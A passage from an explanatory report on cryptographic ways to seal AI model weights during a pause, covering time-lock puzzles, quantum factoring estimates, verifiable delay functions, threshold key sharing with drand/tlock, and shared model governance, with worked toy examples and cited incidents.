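Puzzles look more practical over shorter periods. *Mitigating Risk while Complying with Data Retention Laws* (Vargas, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) describes Dragchute, a system for records that companies rarely use but must keep by law. It is designed for the case where a thief steals everything on a company's computers, including its encryption keys. Dragchute therefore encrypts the records, locks the keys behind repeated squaring and destroys all the secrets that would provide a shortcut. Both the company and a thief then have to do the squarings to read the records.

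The design hides each bit of the key behind the last bit of a different value near the end of the chain of squarings. It also produces a certificate that lets an outsider quickly check that the squarings will open the lock. The certificate reveals the value at the halfway point, so the maker has to double the number of squarings to keep the same delay. The doubling takes the maker almost no extra computation. In tests that used 686 days of computing time in total, Vargas and colleagues found that a lock of about a month added less than 6 per cent to the computation needed for ordinary encryption.

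They intended delays of one or two months, and wrote that locking everyone out for years was "neither practical nor desirable". Courts and regulators may need a company's records, so a long delay would defeat the purpose of keeping them. The parties to a pause might want everyone locked out for years, so the argument that this is undesirable would not apply to them, but they would still have to predict hardware speeds.

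A developer could instead use a one-month puzzle, so that the other parties had a month to respond once someone began squaring. But they would need another way to find out that it had begun, because the lock gives no sign that anyone is trying to open it. For this reason, Vargas and colleagues, who want a delay to give a company time to act after a theft, rely on separate security software to detect the theft. Squaring takes only one chip, and Fabrot did it at home for years without MIT finding out. A dishonest signatory with a copy of the puzzle could begin on the day of the sealing, have the key a month later and keep it until it was useful.

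### If someone can factor the modulus

Faster chips shorten the time a puzzle stays locked, but anyone who could factor $n$ could bypass the lock entirely. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a sufficiently large quantum computer factor $n$ efficiently. It works by finding how often the powers of a number repeat modulo $n$.

In the earlier example, with $n = 253$, the powers of 2 repeat every 110 steps. The solver can therefore take multiples of 110 off the exponent 1,024, which leaves 34, and calculate

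$$2^{34} = 2^{32} \times 2^2 \equiv 81 \times 4 = 324 \equiv 71 \pmod{253}.$$

This value hides the key, and computing it this way takes five squarings and one multiplication instead of ten squarings. At full size, someone who knew how often the powers repeat could open a thousand-year puzzle almost as quickly as a one-month puzzle, so adding more squarings would not help.

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to factor $n$ has fallen quickly. In 2021 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could factor a 2,048-bit $n$ in eight hours. Most would correct errors, because physical qubits are unreliable. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. He built on a method that needed about a sixth as many error-corrected qubits as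 the 2021 design but several hundred times as many operations, and he reduced the number of operations.

Several estimates from 2026 are lower still. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, designed a machine made of linked modules, which may be easier to build than a single large one. They found that splitting the machine up would add only 16 per cent to the running time. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites a design by Webster and colleagues with 100,000 qubits, and another that would take 3.14 days with 22,593 "cat qubits", which are designed to have fewer errors of one kind. It also cites Cain and colleagues, who argue that Shor's algorithm could run on as few as 10,000 atomic qubits.

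The calculation has also become shorter. Gidney and Ekerå's method needed about 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, which are basic operations on three qubits. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) uses a search driven by a language model to bring the count below a billion.

These calculations describe future machines and make different assumptions about the hardware, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the design by Webster and colleagues needs only a two-hundredth of the qubits in Gidney and Ekerå's 2021 estimate. A developer that sealed a model today for five years would be betting that nobody builds such a machine in that time. A machine built after the five years would do no harm, and might even help by solving a puzzle that ordinary computers had not yet finished.

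The same machine would threaten many other ways of locking a content key. Someone who had copied a content key encrypted with a key-holder's RSA public key could use the machine to decrypt it. Many newer systems use elliptic curves, but Shor's algorithm breaks those too. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) analyses attacks on both RSA-2048 and P-256, a common elliptic curve. An attacker could also forge signatures that rely on either system, including a signed order to release a key. Shor's algorithm does not break good hash functions or the symmetric cipher that protects the weights file.

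### Puzzles that might survive a quantum computer

The main proposal for replacing repeated squaring is the lattice-based puzzle of Agrawal and colleagues, which takes more computation to make. Unless the parties share random data generated in advance, making a puzzle that lasts a hundred times longer takes about ten times as much work. With a squaring puzzle, the same increase takes only about seven more squarings.

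These figures describe only how the time and space needed to make a puzzle grow. Nobody is known to have measured how many seconds or gigabytes it would take to make a five-year lattice puzzle, and there has been no public test comparable to LCS35. Solving the puzzle also takes a fixed number of steps, so a solver with faster hardware would still finish early.

A chain of hashes may be the more practical choice for a developer worried about quantum computers, because it has no modulus to factor. If the developer computes the chain on the specialised chips that Bitcoin miners use, a surprise like Cryptophage's may also be less likely.

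## What does a verifiable delay function add?

A verifiable delay function (VDF) is a slow sequential computation whose result anyone can check quickly. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal definition, which has three parts.

- Setup takes a security level and a number of steps $t$, and produces public parameters.
- Eval takes any input $x$ and, after $t$ successive steps, produces a result $y$, usually with a short proof $\pi$.
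- Verify takes $x$, $y$ and $\pi$, and accepts or rejects in far less time than Eval took.

Extra processors must not let anyone find $y$ in significantly fewer than $t$ steps, even with time to prepare before seeing $x$. It must also be infeasible to find a different result that passes the check for the same input.

A VDF provides evidence that someone did a long computation, which might help the parties to a pause, but it hides no message, so it cannot seal weights by itself. Nobody is supposed to have the shortcut that a puzzle's maker uses, so a developer who wanted to lock a content key with $y$ for five years would first have to spend five years computing $y$.

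### Checking ten squarings without repeating them

A long chain of hashes is a delay function, but the simplest way to check its output is to compute the whole chain again. Wesolowski (2018), in *Efficient verifiable delay functions*, found a much shorter check for repeated squaring.

The earlier puzzle had $n = 253$, $a = 2$ and $t = 10$. The prover has done the ten squarings and wants to convince a checker, who does not know the primes 11 and 23, that the result is 71.

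1. The prover announces 71.
2. The checker picks a random prime, say 7.
3. The prover divides the exponent by it, getting $2^{10} = 7 \times 146 + 2$, and sends $2^{146} \bmod 253 = 31$.
4. The checker works out the remainder, 2, and confirms that

$$31^7 \times 2^2 \equiv 81 \times 4 = 324 \equiv 71 \pmod{253}.$$

The check works because $(2^{146})^7 \times 2^2 = 2^{1024}$, which is what ten squarings produce. Checking this way saves no work on a computation this short. For the thirty-day puzzle of 2.6 trillion squarings, however, the checker needs only about 41 steps to find the remainder, followed by two fairly small exponentiations. The proof is a single number modulo $n$, or 256 bytes if $n$ has 2,048 bits.

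A verifiable delay function requires the prover to make a proof as well as do the squarings. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch (2024), in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*, estimate that making the proof takes roughly as many operations as the squarings. But the prover can split this work among processors, and with a hundred of them it adds only about 1 per cent to the total time.

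Suppose the prover lies and announces 100. To pass the check, they need a number whose seventh power, multiplied by 4, is 100 modulo 253, which means they need a seventh root of 25. They learn which root they need only after announcing the result, and nobody knows a practical way to find such roots modulo a large $n$ without knowing its factors.

Someone who knows the factors can do it easily. Here $\varphi(n) = 220$ and $7 \times 63 = 441 = 2 \times 220 + 1$, so raising a number to the 63rd power undoes raising it to the seventh. The liar computes $25^{63} \equiv 49$ and sends 49. The checker computes $49^7 \times 4 \equiv 100$ and accepts the lie. The same person could also compute the true result without the delay.

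A VDF's modulus must therefore be one whose primes nobody knows. Several parties can generate it jointly, but Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) report in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* that this has proved difficult and error-prone to implement. Wesolowski suggested using class groups instead. These are number systems determined by a single public prime, so there is no secret to erase. Cryptographers have studied class groups less, and have already found some primes that produce weak ones.

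The prover can also pick the prime by hashing the claim, which removes the need for a live checker. A dishonest prover can then try many false claims until one produces a prime that makes the false proof pass. Boneh and colleagues show in their survey that a 128-bit prime, which is safe with a live checker, could then be defeated with about $2^{64}$ units of work, so they recommend 256 bits.

Krzysztof Pietrzak's proof, published in 2019, splits the computation in half instead. In the example, the prover reveals that the value after five squarings is 81, which leaves two claims to check, that five squarings lead from 2 to 81 and that five more lead from 81 to 71. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and merges them into one claim, that five squarings lead from $2^3 \times 81 \equiv 142$ to $81^3 \times 71 \equiv 144$. Each repetition halves the number of squarings to check, until only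 one is left. For 2.6 trillion squarings, the proof contains about 41 numbers instead of Wesolowski's one, but the prover needs only a few million extra operations to make it. Pietrzak's proof also relies on a weaker security assumption. Outside cryptography, the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers test enormous numbers for primality, already uses proofs of this general type to check the volunteers' work.

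### One computation that opens many files

*Delay encryption* does hide messages. *Proofs of sequential communication delays from physical assumptions and their applications* (Baum, David and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Jeffrey Burdges and Luca De Feo, who published it in 2021. Senders all encrypt to a shared label, which can be any string of text. The decryption key for that label takes a long time to compute, but it opens every message encrypted to the label.

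If ten developers locked their content keys to one label, a single slow computation would open all ten models. Whoever had the fastest chip could then read all ten before anyone else, unless they had to publish the key. If each model had a separate puzzle instead, that person could read one rival's model while the others stayed locked.

The delay starts when someone begins work on the label, even if nobody has encrypted anything to it yet. If the parties announced the label a year before the sealing, a dishonest signatory could have a year's head start. The parties would therefore have to choose the label at the last moment, in a way that nobody could predict.

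The original scheme uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Biryukov and colleagues say the security of isogeny-based VDFs rests on relatively new assumptions. Anyone sealing a model for years would rely on those assumptions for the whole period.

### Designs that lost part of their delay

The Ethereum blockchain uses a lottery to decide who adds the next blocks of transactions. Groups of 32 participants supply the random input, and the last participant can try several values and submit the most favourable one. A VDF would prevent this by making the outcome take too long to calculate before the submission is due. Ethereum's researchers first tried squaring modulo an $n$ with secret factors, then turned to MinRoot, a design that needs no secrets and is simple to build in hardware.

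MinRoot repeatedly takes a fifth root modulo a known 256-bit prime. Its designers assumed that each root needed about 256 successive multiplications, and wanted no attacker to be able to finish more than twice as fast as the standard implementation. Supranational, Peffers's company, built a custom MinRoot chip that took 230 nanoseconds per round. Its engineers thought a better chip could be up to three times faster, even without new mathematics.

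Biryukov and colleagues then showed how to compute the roots partly in parallel. The root of a product is the product of the roots, so an attacker can rewrite a hard number as a product of small ones, find their roots separately and multiply them. One version cuts the 256 steps to 68 using about 33 million processors, each roughly the size of a multiplication circuit. Another needs only six steps, but would take more than $10^{16}$ processors. The researchers were unsure whether anyone could build such machines, but the attacks broke MinRoot's stated guarantee and applied to two other designs, Sloth++ and Veedo.

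The *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* describes the attack as the result of three days' work by leading cryptanalysts, and acknowledges that MinRoot had received less scrutiny than older assumptions such as repeated squaring. MinRoot already had its own chip by then. The attack targets roots modulo a known prime, so it does not break repeated squaring modulo a number with secret factors. It is still a good reason to prefer repeated squaring for anything that has to last for years.

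According to Biryukov and colleagues, Ethereum and Filecoin, a network for storing files, put their plans to use the design on hold. VDFs remain important in blockchains that use stored data instead of energy-intensive mining, such as Chia. Research also continues. *PoVD* (2026) proposes a new way for a blockchain's participants to reach agreement using a VDF, and *Slow and Steady* (2026) proposes using one to stop people profiting from control over the order of transactions. These applications need much shorter delays than a pause would.

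### Using satellites as a clock

*CaSCaDE* (Baum, David and colleagues, 2023) replaces computation with the time a signal takes to travel between satellites. A faster chip does not shorten the journey, because no signal can travel faster than light. The first satellite signs a message and the time, then sends both to the second. The second satellite checks that the message arrived when it should have, adds its own signature and sends everything on. The finished chain of signatures proves the delay, and anyone can check it because the satellites' positions are public.

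The same method can lock a key. Baum and colleagues describe a puzzle in which the satellites share a decryption key, and each removes its part of the encryption before passing the message on. They also build delay encryption this way, with each satellite contributing part of the key for a label.

The method requires at least one honest satellite, because if all were dishonest, they could pool their secrets and open the message without sending it anywhere. Even with one honest satellite, the guaranteed delay may be shorter than the full journey time. In one example, a message passes through three parties over two links that each take at least one unit of time. If the first two conspire, the third can be sure of only one unit of delay, because the other two may have signed together. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can tamper with a satellite in orbit if its software cannot be updated,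 but whoever built it could have tampered with it before launch.

Long delays also need many hops. Light covers 3,000 kilometres in about a hundredth of a second, so a one-hour delay at that spacing would take 360,000 hops, and five years would take nearly 16 billion. If one satellite fails to sign, the run stops and the others may have to start again without it. Sayadi and colleagues object that the scheme ties the delay to complex infrastructure.

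Cryptosat, a space cryptography company, has designed a similar system that also accounts for delays in the satellite's computer and radio. Baum and colleagues said they had not tested their own system in orbit because they "could not buy a few satellites". For now, this approach might work for timing short delays, but it is unlikely to be a way to seal a model for years.

### How much time does a proof certify?

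A developer could use a VDF to show how old a sealed file is. When it sealed the file, it would feed the hash of the ciphertext into the VDF and keep the computation running. Three years later, it could give inspectors a proof that someone had done a certain number of squarings since that hash existed. This would be evidence that the developer had not recently replaced the file.

But the proof only certifies a number of steps, so the inspectors have to guess the speed of the developer's machine to work out how long those steps took. If the machine was ten times faster than they assumed, the developer could have sealed a different file less than four months before the inspection and still produced a "three-year" proof. Boneh and colleagues call this use of VDFs fragile for the same reason. *Slow and Steady* assumes a rule that converts computing steps into rounds of the blockchain, but the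 parties to a pause would have to find such a rule for a rival's secret hardware.

*Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) gives a tenfold speed advantage as a reasonable estimate, based on overclocking records for ordinary processors. That is too low for this purpose, because a custom chip might square about 200 times faster than Fabrot's processor. If the developer might have such a chip, a proof of squaring that would take an ordinary processor one year guarantees less than two days of elapsed time.

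A hash of the ciphertext in the pause agreement would date the file much more simply than a VDF would. Neither method would show whether the developer had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights. A running VDF also would not stop the developer's other computers from training a new model.

Proof of replication, a related technique, could help prevent the loss of the sealed file. Suppose three institutions each promise to store a copy of the ciphertext. To save money, they might secretly share one. Boneh and colleagues describe how each institution could store a version of the file made with a slow encoding that depends on the institution's name. An inspector then asks for random blocks and sets a deadline too short for the institution to encode them again. If an institution had kept only 90 per cent of its copy, fifty requests would expose it more than 99 per cent of the time. The parties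 would need to know roughly how fast the institution could redo the encoding, and the test could not rule out other copies elsewhere.

### Drawing inspectors by lot

A better use of a VDF in a pause is to run a lottery. The parties may want to choose inspectors or key-holders at random, so that nobody can bribe them in advance, but each may suspect the others of rigging the draw.

They could each commit to a secret random number, then reveal and combine the numbers. However, the last party to reveal would know the outcome before anyone else and could withhold its number if it disliked the result. Using public data such as share prices is no safer. Boneh and colleagues point out that a trader who can nudge ten prices up or down just before the market closes can choose among $2^{10}$, or 1,024, outcomes.

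Arjen Lenstra and Wesolowski proposed a lottery called Unicorn that avoids this. Suppose ten signatories have one hour to post random numbers publicly. When the hour is up, anyone can hash all the numbers together and run the result through a VDF that takes longer than an hour. A hash of the VDF's output determines the inspectors. The last signatory to post can see everyone else's numbers, but cannot work out before the hour ends which inspectors a given number would select. Nine conspiring signatories cannot steer the draw if the tenth posts a random number. Other lotteries often need a majority of the participants to be honest.

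Uncertainty about hardware does much less harm here, because the parties can choose a longer delay. If they fear that someone has a chip 200 times faster than an ordinary processor, they can set the VDF to take nine days on the ordinary processor, and so more than an hour on the chip. They would then wait nine days for the result, or less than half a day with an FPGA like Cryptophage's, which is a minor delay for inspectors.

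Quantum computers are also less of a threat to the lottery than to sealed files, because a machine built in 2032 could open a file sealed today but could not change a draw held in 2027. The modulus needs more care, since a signatory that secretly knew its factors could calculate within the hour the outcome each possible number would produce, then post the number whose outcome it preferred.

The draw is only as fair as the list of candidates. If a signatory has filled half the list with its allies, a perfectly random draw will still pick one of them about half the time.

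## Can a group of key-holders release the key on a date or by vote?

A developer can split the content key among several people or institutions who agree on when to release it, instead of hiding it behind a computation. The key-holders can release it on a set date, so the timing doesn't depend on who has the fastest chip. They can also decide by vote or by weighing evidence, which is impossible with a puzzle. But the seal depends on enough of them staying honest throughout the pause, and on enough of them still having their shares at the end.

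### Splitting the key

In 1979 Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, whereas many lines can pass through one.

Suppose the key is 9, and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. The developer picks a random slope, say 5, and works modulo 17:

$$f(x) = 9 + 5x \bmod 17.$$

Holder 1 receives $f(1) = 14$, holder 2 receives $f(2) = 2$ and holder 3 receives $f(3) = 7$. The key is the value at $x = 0$, which nobody receives. The developer then erases the key and the slope.

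Holders 1 and 3 can rebuild the key by working out the slope. Between their two points the value changes by $7 - 14 = -7$, which is 10 modulo 17. That is two steps along the line, so the slope is 5, and one step back from 14 gives 9. They get the same answer from a weighted sum of their shares:

$$10 \times 14 + 8 \times 7 = 196 \equiv 9 \pmod{17}.$$

The weights 10 and 8 depend only on which holders take part. Mathematicians call this method Lagrange interpolation.

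Holder 1 learns nothing about the key from the number 14 alone, because the developer chose the slope at random and every key $k$ from 0 to 16 fits that share if the slope is $14 - k$. No amount of computing power can narrow down the key, so the split, unlike the squaring puzzle, does not depend on an unproved conjecture. For a threshold of three, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line, and raising the threshold by one adds another random coefficient. A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime than 17.

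### Renewing shares and replacing holders

A five-year pause gives a thief time to steal one share in the first year and another in the fourth. The holders can guard against this by renewing their shares without changing the key. They choose a random line that passes through zero, say $3x$, and add its values 3, 6 and 9 to their shares. The new shares are 0, 8 and 16, which lie on the line $9 + 8x$. A thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one would calculate the wrong key, 13. In practice each holder contributes a random line, so nobody knows the total adjustment.

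The holders can also transfer the key to new holders without assembling it. Suppose holders 1 and 3 want to pass it to three successors, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Holder 1 splits the share 14 using the line $14 + 2x$ and sends the successors 16, 1 and 3 respectively. Holder 3 splits the share 7 using $7 + 4x$ and sends them 11, 15 and 2. Each successor multiplies the number from holder 1 by 10 and the number from holder 3 by 8, then adds the results. The sums, 10, 11 and 12, lie on the line $9 + x$, so any two successors can rebuild the key.

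drand, a network of servers that publishes random numbers, uses this kind of handover. According to drand's *Security Model*, the new group can have a different threshold and need not include anyone from the old one. A threshold of members from each group must be online and honest during the handover. drand recommends doing this often, even when the members stay the same.

Renewal works only if the holders delete their old shares, and nobody can check that they have. A government that leaves the group in the third year and keeps its share can still combine it with others from the same period, so enough former holders could open the seal without the current ones. Renewal also doesn't help once a thief has collected enough shares from one period, because the key stays the same.

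An attacker can also target the handover procedure. In *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, drand developer McClurg (2025) describes a flaw that let one operator's server approve a membership change on behalf of the others. A dishonest operator could have removed the other members step by step, lowering the threshold until its own machines were enough to recover the group's secret. The flaw entered the software in June 2024. Reviewers who read every line of the new software missed it, as did auditors who examined the changes to its cryptography. A member reported the flaw in February 2025, and the developers released a corrected version the next day. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on any major network, because other members would have noticed at once.

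### Choosing the threshold

Suppose there are seven holders, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. The seal opens early if the number of dishonest holders reaches the threshold $t$:

$$P(\text{early}) = \sum_{k=t}^{7} \binom{7}{k} (0.1)^k (0.9)^{7-k}.$$

Suppose instead that all seven are honest, but each has a 10 per cent chance of being absent at release time. The seal fails to open if fewer than $t$ are present. The 10 per cent figure is only illustrative, but it shows how quickly the risk of failure rises with $t$.

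| Holders needed, out of seven | Opens early | Fails to open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

With a threshold of four, the two risks are equal, because it takes four dishonest holders to open the seal early and four absent ones to keep it closed. A developer more worried about an early opening might choose five, which makes an early opening about 15 times less likely but a failed one about nine times more likely. It also lets any three holders block the opening by refusing to take part. Requiring all seven makes an early opening extremely unlikely, but the seal would fail to open more than half the time.

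In the 2025 online election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for cryptographers, three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted votes, and all three had to take part in decryption. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. *When your security is too secure* reproduces a statement in which the IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that it was technically impossible to obtain the result.

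The IACR had wanted to prevent any two trustees from colluding to read the votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the group of professional cryptographers seems to have considered this a much greater risk than locking themselves out. If each trustee has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key, a rule that requires all three keys fails about 3 per cent of the time, while a rule that requires any two fails about 0.03 per cent of the time. The IACR required any two keys for the repeat election, according to Schneier on Security, so two trustees could now collude. The IACR was able to hold the vote again, from 21 November to 20 December according to DIGIT, but a developer that lost its sealed model this way would have to train another.

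### Holders who fail together

The figures for seven holders assume that each one acts independently, but states in an alliance do not. Suppose four of the seven holders are allies who always act together, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they decide to cheat. With a threshold of four, the chance of an early opening is then 10 per cent, about 37 times the figure in the table. Raising the threshold to five reduces the chance to 2.7 per cent, because the allies need one more holder to cheat, but that is still about 150 times the table's figure. The four allies could also block the opening.

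Adding more holders does not help much if the new ones join the same alliance. The parties could instead split the key between the rival alliances first. For example, they could write the key 9 as $14 + 12$ modulo 17, give 14 to one alliance and 12 to the other, and let each split its number among its members. Neither alliance could then open the seal alone. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of cheating, both would cheat only 1 per cent of the time. But either alliance could keep the model sealed by withholding or losing its number. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the seal would fail to open 19 per cent of the time.

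Holders can also fail together because they use the same software. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) describes an example from a drand test network that began with twelve servers, or nodes, and a threshold of seven. Two nodes dropped out because of software faults during a renewal, and a third lost contact after its operator failed to upgrade it. At a fourth, a new employee accidentally overwrote the key. That left eight nodes, one more than the network needed.

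The developers then issued an update that made some nodes try to connect without encryption to others that expected it. So many nodes lost contact with each other that the network stopped producing results for about 45 minutes. The first four losses happened over many months and had mostly separate causes, but the update affected the remaining nodes almost at once. Key-holders for a sealed model would be safer if they ran several independently written programs, and they would have to replace lost members promptly.

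### Encrypting to a date

In Rivest and colleagues' 1996 scheme, each trusted agent publishes a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. Agents don't need to coordinate, so anyone can become one. Each agent generates its secrets backwards from a date far in the future, so anyone who has the latest secret can calculate all the earlier ones. A reader who missed the release date could still open the message. Rivest and colleagues also described a version in which the agent publishes a public key for every future date in advance, then releases the matching private keys one by one. This lets the sender encrypt without contacting the agent. Storing one key for each day of the next fifty years would take about 3.6 megabytes.

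In *Timelock Encryption*, a retrospective talk at an event of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Melissaris and Romailler (2025) call this approach authority-based, as opposed to puzzle-based. They worked on a modern version that replaces the single authority with a network in which any member may be malicious. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes this system, which uses the drand network. Every few seconds, drand's members complete a *round* by jointly signing its number. A sender encrypts a message to a future round, and that round's signature is the key that decrypts it.

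The earlier example shows how this works. Suppose the group's secret is again 9, and that hashing the round's number gives 4. The signature is $9 \times 4 = 36 \equiv 2$. Holder 1 multiplies the hash by a share of 14 and publishes 5, while holder 3 multiplies it by 7 and publishes 11. Cloudflare, a member of the network, explains in its documentation that anyone can combine such partial signatures by Lagrange interpolation. With the same weights as before,

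$$10 \times 5 + 8 \times 11 = 138 \equiv 2 \pmod{17}.$$

The holders have produced the signature without assembling the secret. They can do this again in every round.

The sender locks a content key by choosing a random number, say 3, and masking the key with $3 \times 4 \times 9 = 108 \equiv 6$. Once the signature is published, a reader calculates $3 \times 2 = 6$ and removes the mask.

Anyone could do this early with plain numbers, so the real system hides each number in a point on an elliptic curve. There is no known practical way for today's computers to recover it. An operation called a pairing takes two such points and gives a result that hides the product of their numbers, but that result cannot go into another pairing. The sender knows the 3, so they need only one pairing to multiply it by the hidden 4 and 9. Everyone else has only hidden versions of all three numbers, and one pairing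 can multiply only two of them. The signature combines the 4 and the 9 in a single point, so after its release a reader also needs only one pairing.

drand's current network for this purpose, quicknet, completes a round every three seconds. Five years is 52,596,000 rounds, so a developer would add that number to the current round and encrypt its content key to the result. Nobody would have to compute anything during the five years. *tlock* stresses that the network also does no work for individual messages. Its members would not need to know that the sealed model existed, and they could not hold back the signature for that one file without holding it back from everyone else.

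All the signatories would get the decryption key at about the same time, whereas with a puzzle the owner of the fastest chip gets it first. Everyone else would get the key then too, including a thief who had copied the ciphertext. To keep a thief from reading the weights, the developer could also encrypt them under a second key that it holds itself. drand's software guide, *tlock*, shows how to add this layer. The developer could not then read the model before the date, and nobody else could read it afterwards without the developer's key. If the developer lost that key, it would lose the model, so it might split the key among its directors.

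The guarantee fails if enough members of the network conspire. *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, by a drand cryptographer (Romailler, 2023), explains that anyone who controls a threshold of shares at any one time can calculate every future signature. The conspirators could produce the signature for a 2031 round today, open the model in private and keep running the network normally. Renewing the shares later would not stop them, and the other parties would have no sign that the seal had failed.

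An accidental loss is easier to spot. As Cloudflare explains, each holder's share has a matching public value, which anyone can use to check that holder's partial signatures. A drand member therefore proves that it still has its share every time it takes part in a round. The IACR's trustees needed their keys only at the end, so a loss could go unnoticed until it was too late. Key-holders for a sealed model could sign a harmless test message every week and replace anyone who failed.

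### Who keeps the network running?

A coalition called the League of Entropy runs drand. Cloudflare says it decided to set up the network with organisations including NIST, the University of Chile, Kudelski Security and Protocol Labs. In October 2023, drand's quicknet network had a threshold of 12 out of 22 nodes. drand's *Join us as a partner!* gives the current membership as 15 independent organisations.

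Some members may run more than one node. An online discussion of the 1996 paper mentions 18 organisations running the 22 nodes. If that is right, four nodes belonged to organisations that already ran one, so as few as eight organisations could have reached the threshold of 12 nodes. Anyone judging such a network should therefore count the organisations, and the governments with authority over them, as well as the nodes.

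Much of the system also depends on one company, Randamu, which maintains the software. Protocol Labs formed it from its drand team. Romailler, McClurg and colleagues say in *Announcing Randamu!* that it will also look after Protocol Labs' nodes. The members run their nodes for free. In 2026 a funding programme of Filecoin, which uses drand's random numbers, gave Randamu $31,000 for distributing the numbers and renewing the shares every quarter. In his 2025 account of the software flaw, McClurg wrote that the project hoped to raise money for further security audits and had been unable to fund rewards for bug reports.

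Romailler reported in 2023 that the network's nodes had produced a random number every thirty seconds for three years without missing one. However, people mostly use those numbers for lotteries and blockchains, and a frontier model would be a much larger prize for anyone who could bribe or hack the members. The parties to a pause could run the same software on their own network, but they would have to find members they all trusted and pay them to stay.

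Even an honest network can shut down. drand launched fastnet, an earlier network, on 1 March 2023 as its first production network for locking messages. Within months, its developers found that the signatures did not follow a technical standard. This was not a security flaw, but the members voted to shut down fastnet that December and replace it with quicknet. drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move.

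*fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* (Romailler, 2023) warned that nobody would be able to decrypt messages locked to a date after fastnet's shutdown, because the members would delete their shares. The team could not contact the people affected, since anyone can use the network without registering. Romailler advised users to encrypt their messages again with quicknet. A developer that had sealed a model for five years could have done so only if it had secretly kept a copy of the content key it was supposed to erase.

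A network that closes can instead publish its secret, which immediately opens every message locked to a later date. In the online discussion, a commenter who seems to speak for the project says the team preferred deletion because it protects privacy. A developer would agree if it feared an early opening, but would want publication if it feared losing its model. The parties could also require members to hand their shares to a new group before leaving. The public key would stay the same, so old messages would still open on time.

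drand's guide tells users to expect at least five years of security, because a future quantum computer could break its elliptic curves. A five-year seal would use up that whole period.

### Releasing the key by vote

Key-holders can use the same shares to vote. If five of seven must agree, each holder who votes to open the model hands over a share, and five shares rebuild the key. Four holders cannot open the model, and no central official has to count the votes. A state could have two votes by holding two shares.

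The holders should announce their votes in signed statements and release their shares only after five have agreed to open. Otherwise, if four holders publish their shares while the other three are undecided, any of those three could combine its own share with the published ones, recover the content key in private and publicly vote against opening.

The fifth holder to release a share still has an advantage, because it can collect the other four and withhold its own. To reduce this risk, the five could encrypt their shares to the same drand round, an hour ahead, and publish them, so that all the shares become readable at the same time. One holder could still cheat by submitting a meaningless number instead of its share and opening the model alone when the hour was up, but the others would soon find out who had done it.

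Holders can consider evidence that can't be reduced to a date or calculation, such as whether a new monitoring system works. But the cryptography requires only that enough holders combine their shares. If the agreement requires holders to wait for a safety report, five of them can still open the model without one. Holders can also refuse to open it after a favourable report. The parties therefore have to appoint people whose judgement they trust. A vote to open can't be reversed once someone has copied the key.

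### When the key leaks and the file is already public

Besides the insurance file described earlier, WikiLeaks had an encrypted archive of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. In 2010 Julian Assange gave the passphrase to David Leigh, a journalist at the Guardian. Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding printed it in a book in February 2011. The Guardian later said that Assange had described the passphrase as temporary. But copies of the encrypted file were already circulating online, and the passphrase opened all of them. Once people realised this that summer, anyone could read the cables, including informants' names. WikiLeaks published the whole archive in September.

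Re-encrypting the original under a new passphrase would not have protected existing copies. The content key of a sealed model has the same weakness.

The parties should therefore keep the ciphertext in guarded storage, so that key-holders who conspired would also have to steal a 2-terabyte file. Spare copies make the file harder to guard. Keeping three copies in three countries protects the model against fire and war, but gives a thief three places to steal it from. Publishing the ciphertext would almost eliminate the risk of losing it, but would leave the key as the only protection.

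### Sharing the model itself

Once someone rebuilds the content key, they can read the whole model, and the key-holders lose control of it. The holders could keep some control by splitting the weights instead of the key, so that no holder can run the model without the others. This is one form of *shared model governance*.

Suppose one of the model's weights is 9, and two parties hold shares of it, 14 and 12, which add up to 9 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3. The first gets $14 \times 3 \equiv 8$ and the second gets $12 \times 3 \equiv 2$. These results add up to 10, which equals $9 \times 3$ modulo 17, and neither party has seen the weight. A model's computation is mostly multiplication and addition, so the parties can do much of it this way.

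The remaining steps are harder because a model also has to compare numbers, for example to replace negative values with zero, and the parties can do this on split numbers only by exchanging messages. They would have to exchange messages many times for every word the model produced, between data centres that might be on different continents. Each party would also have to store a share at least as large as the weights file and run a calculation about as large as the original.

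A method with less overhead is to give each party some of the model's layers, the successive stages through which it processes an input. The first party runs its layers and sends the result to the next. However, each party can read its own layers, and one that held nine-tenths of them could try to train replacements for the rest, which might take far less computation than training a whole model.

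Unlike sealing the file, either method would let the parties use the model during a pause, for instance to run a safety test, if all of them agreed. Any party could stop the test by switching off its machines. But if all the parties pooled their shares, they could rebuild the weights.

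## Can a ciphertext open itself when a condition is met?

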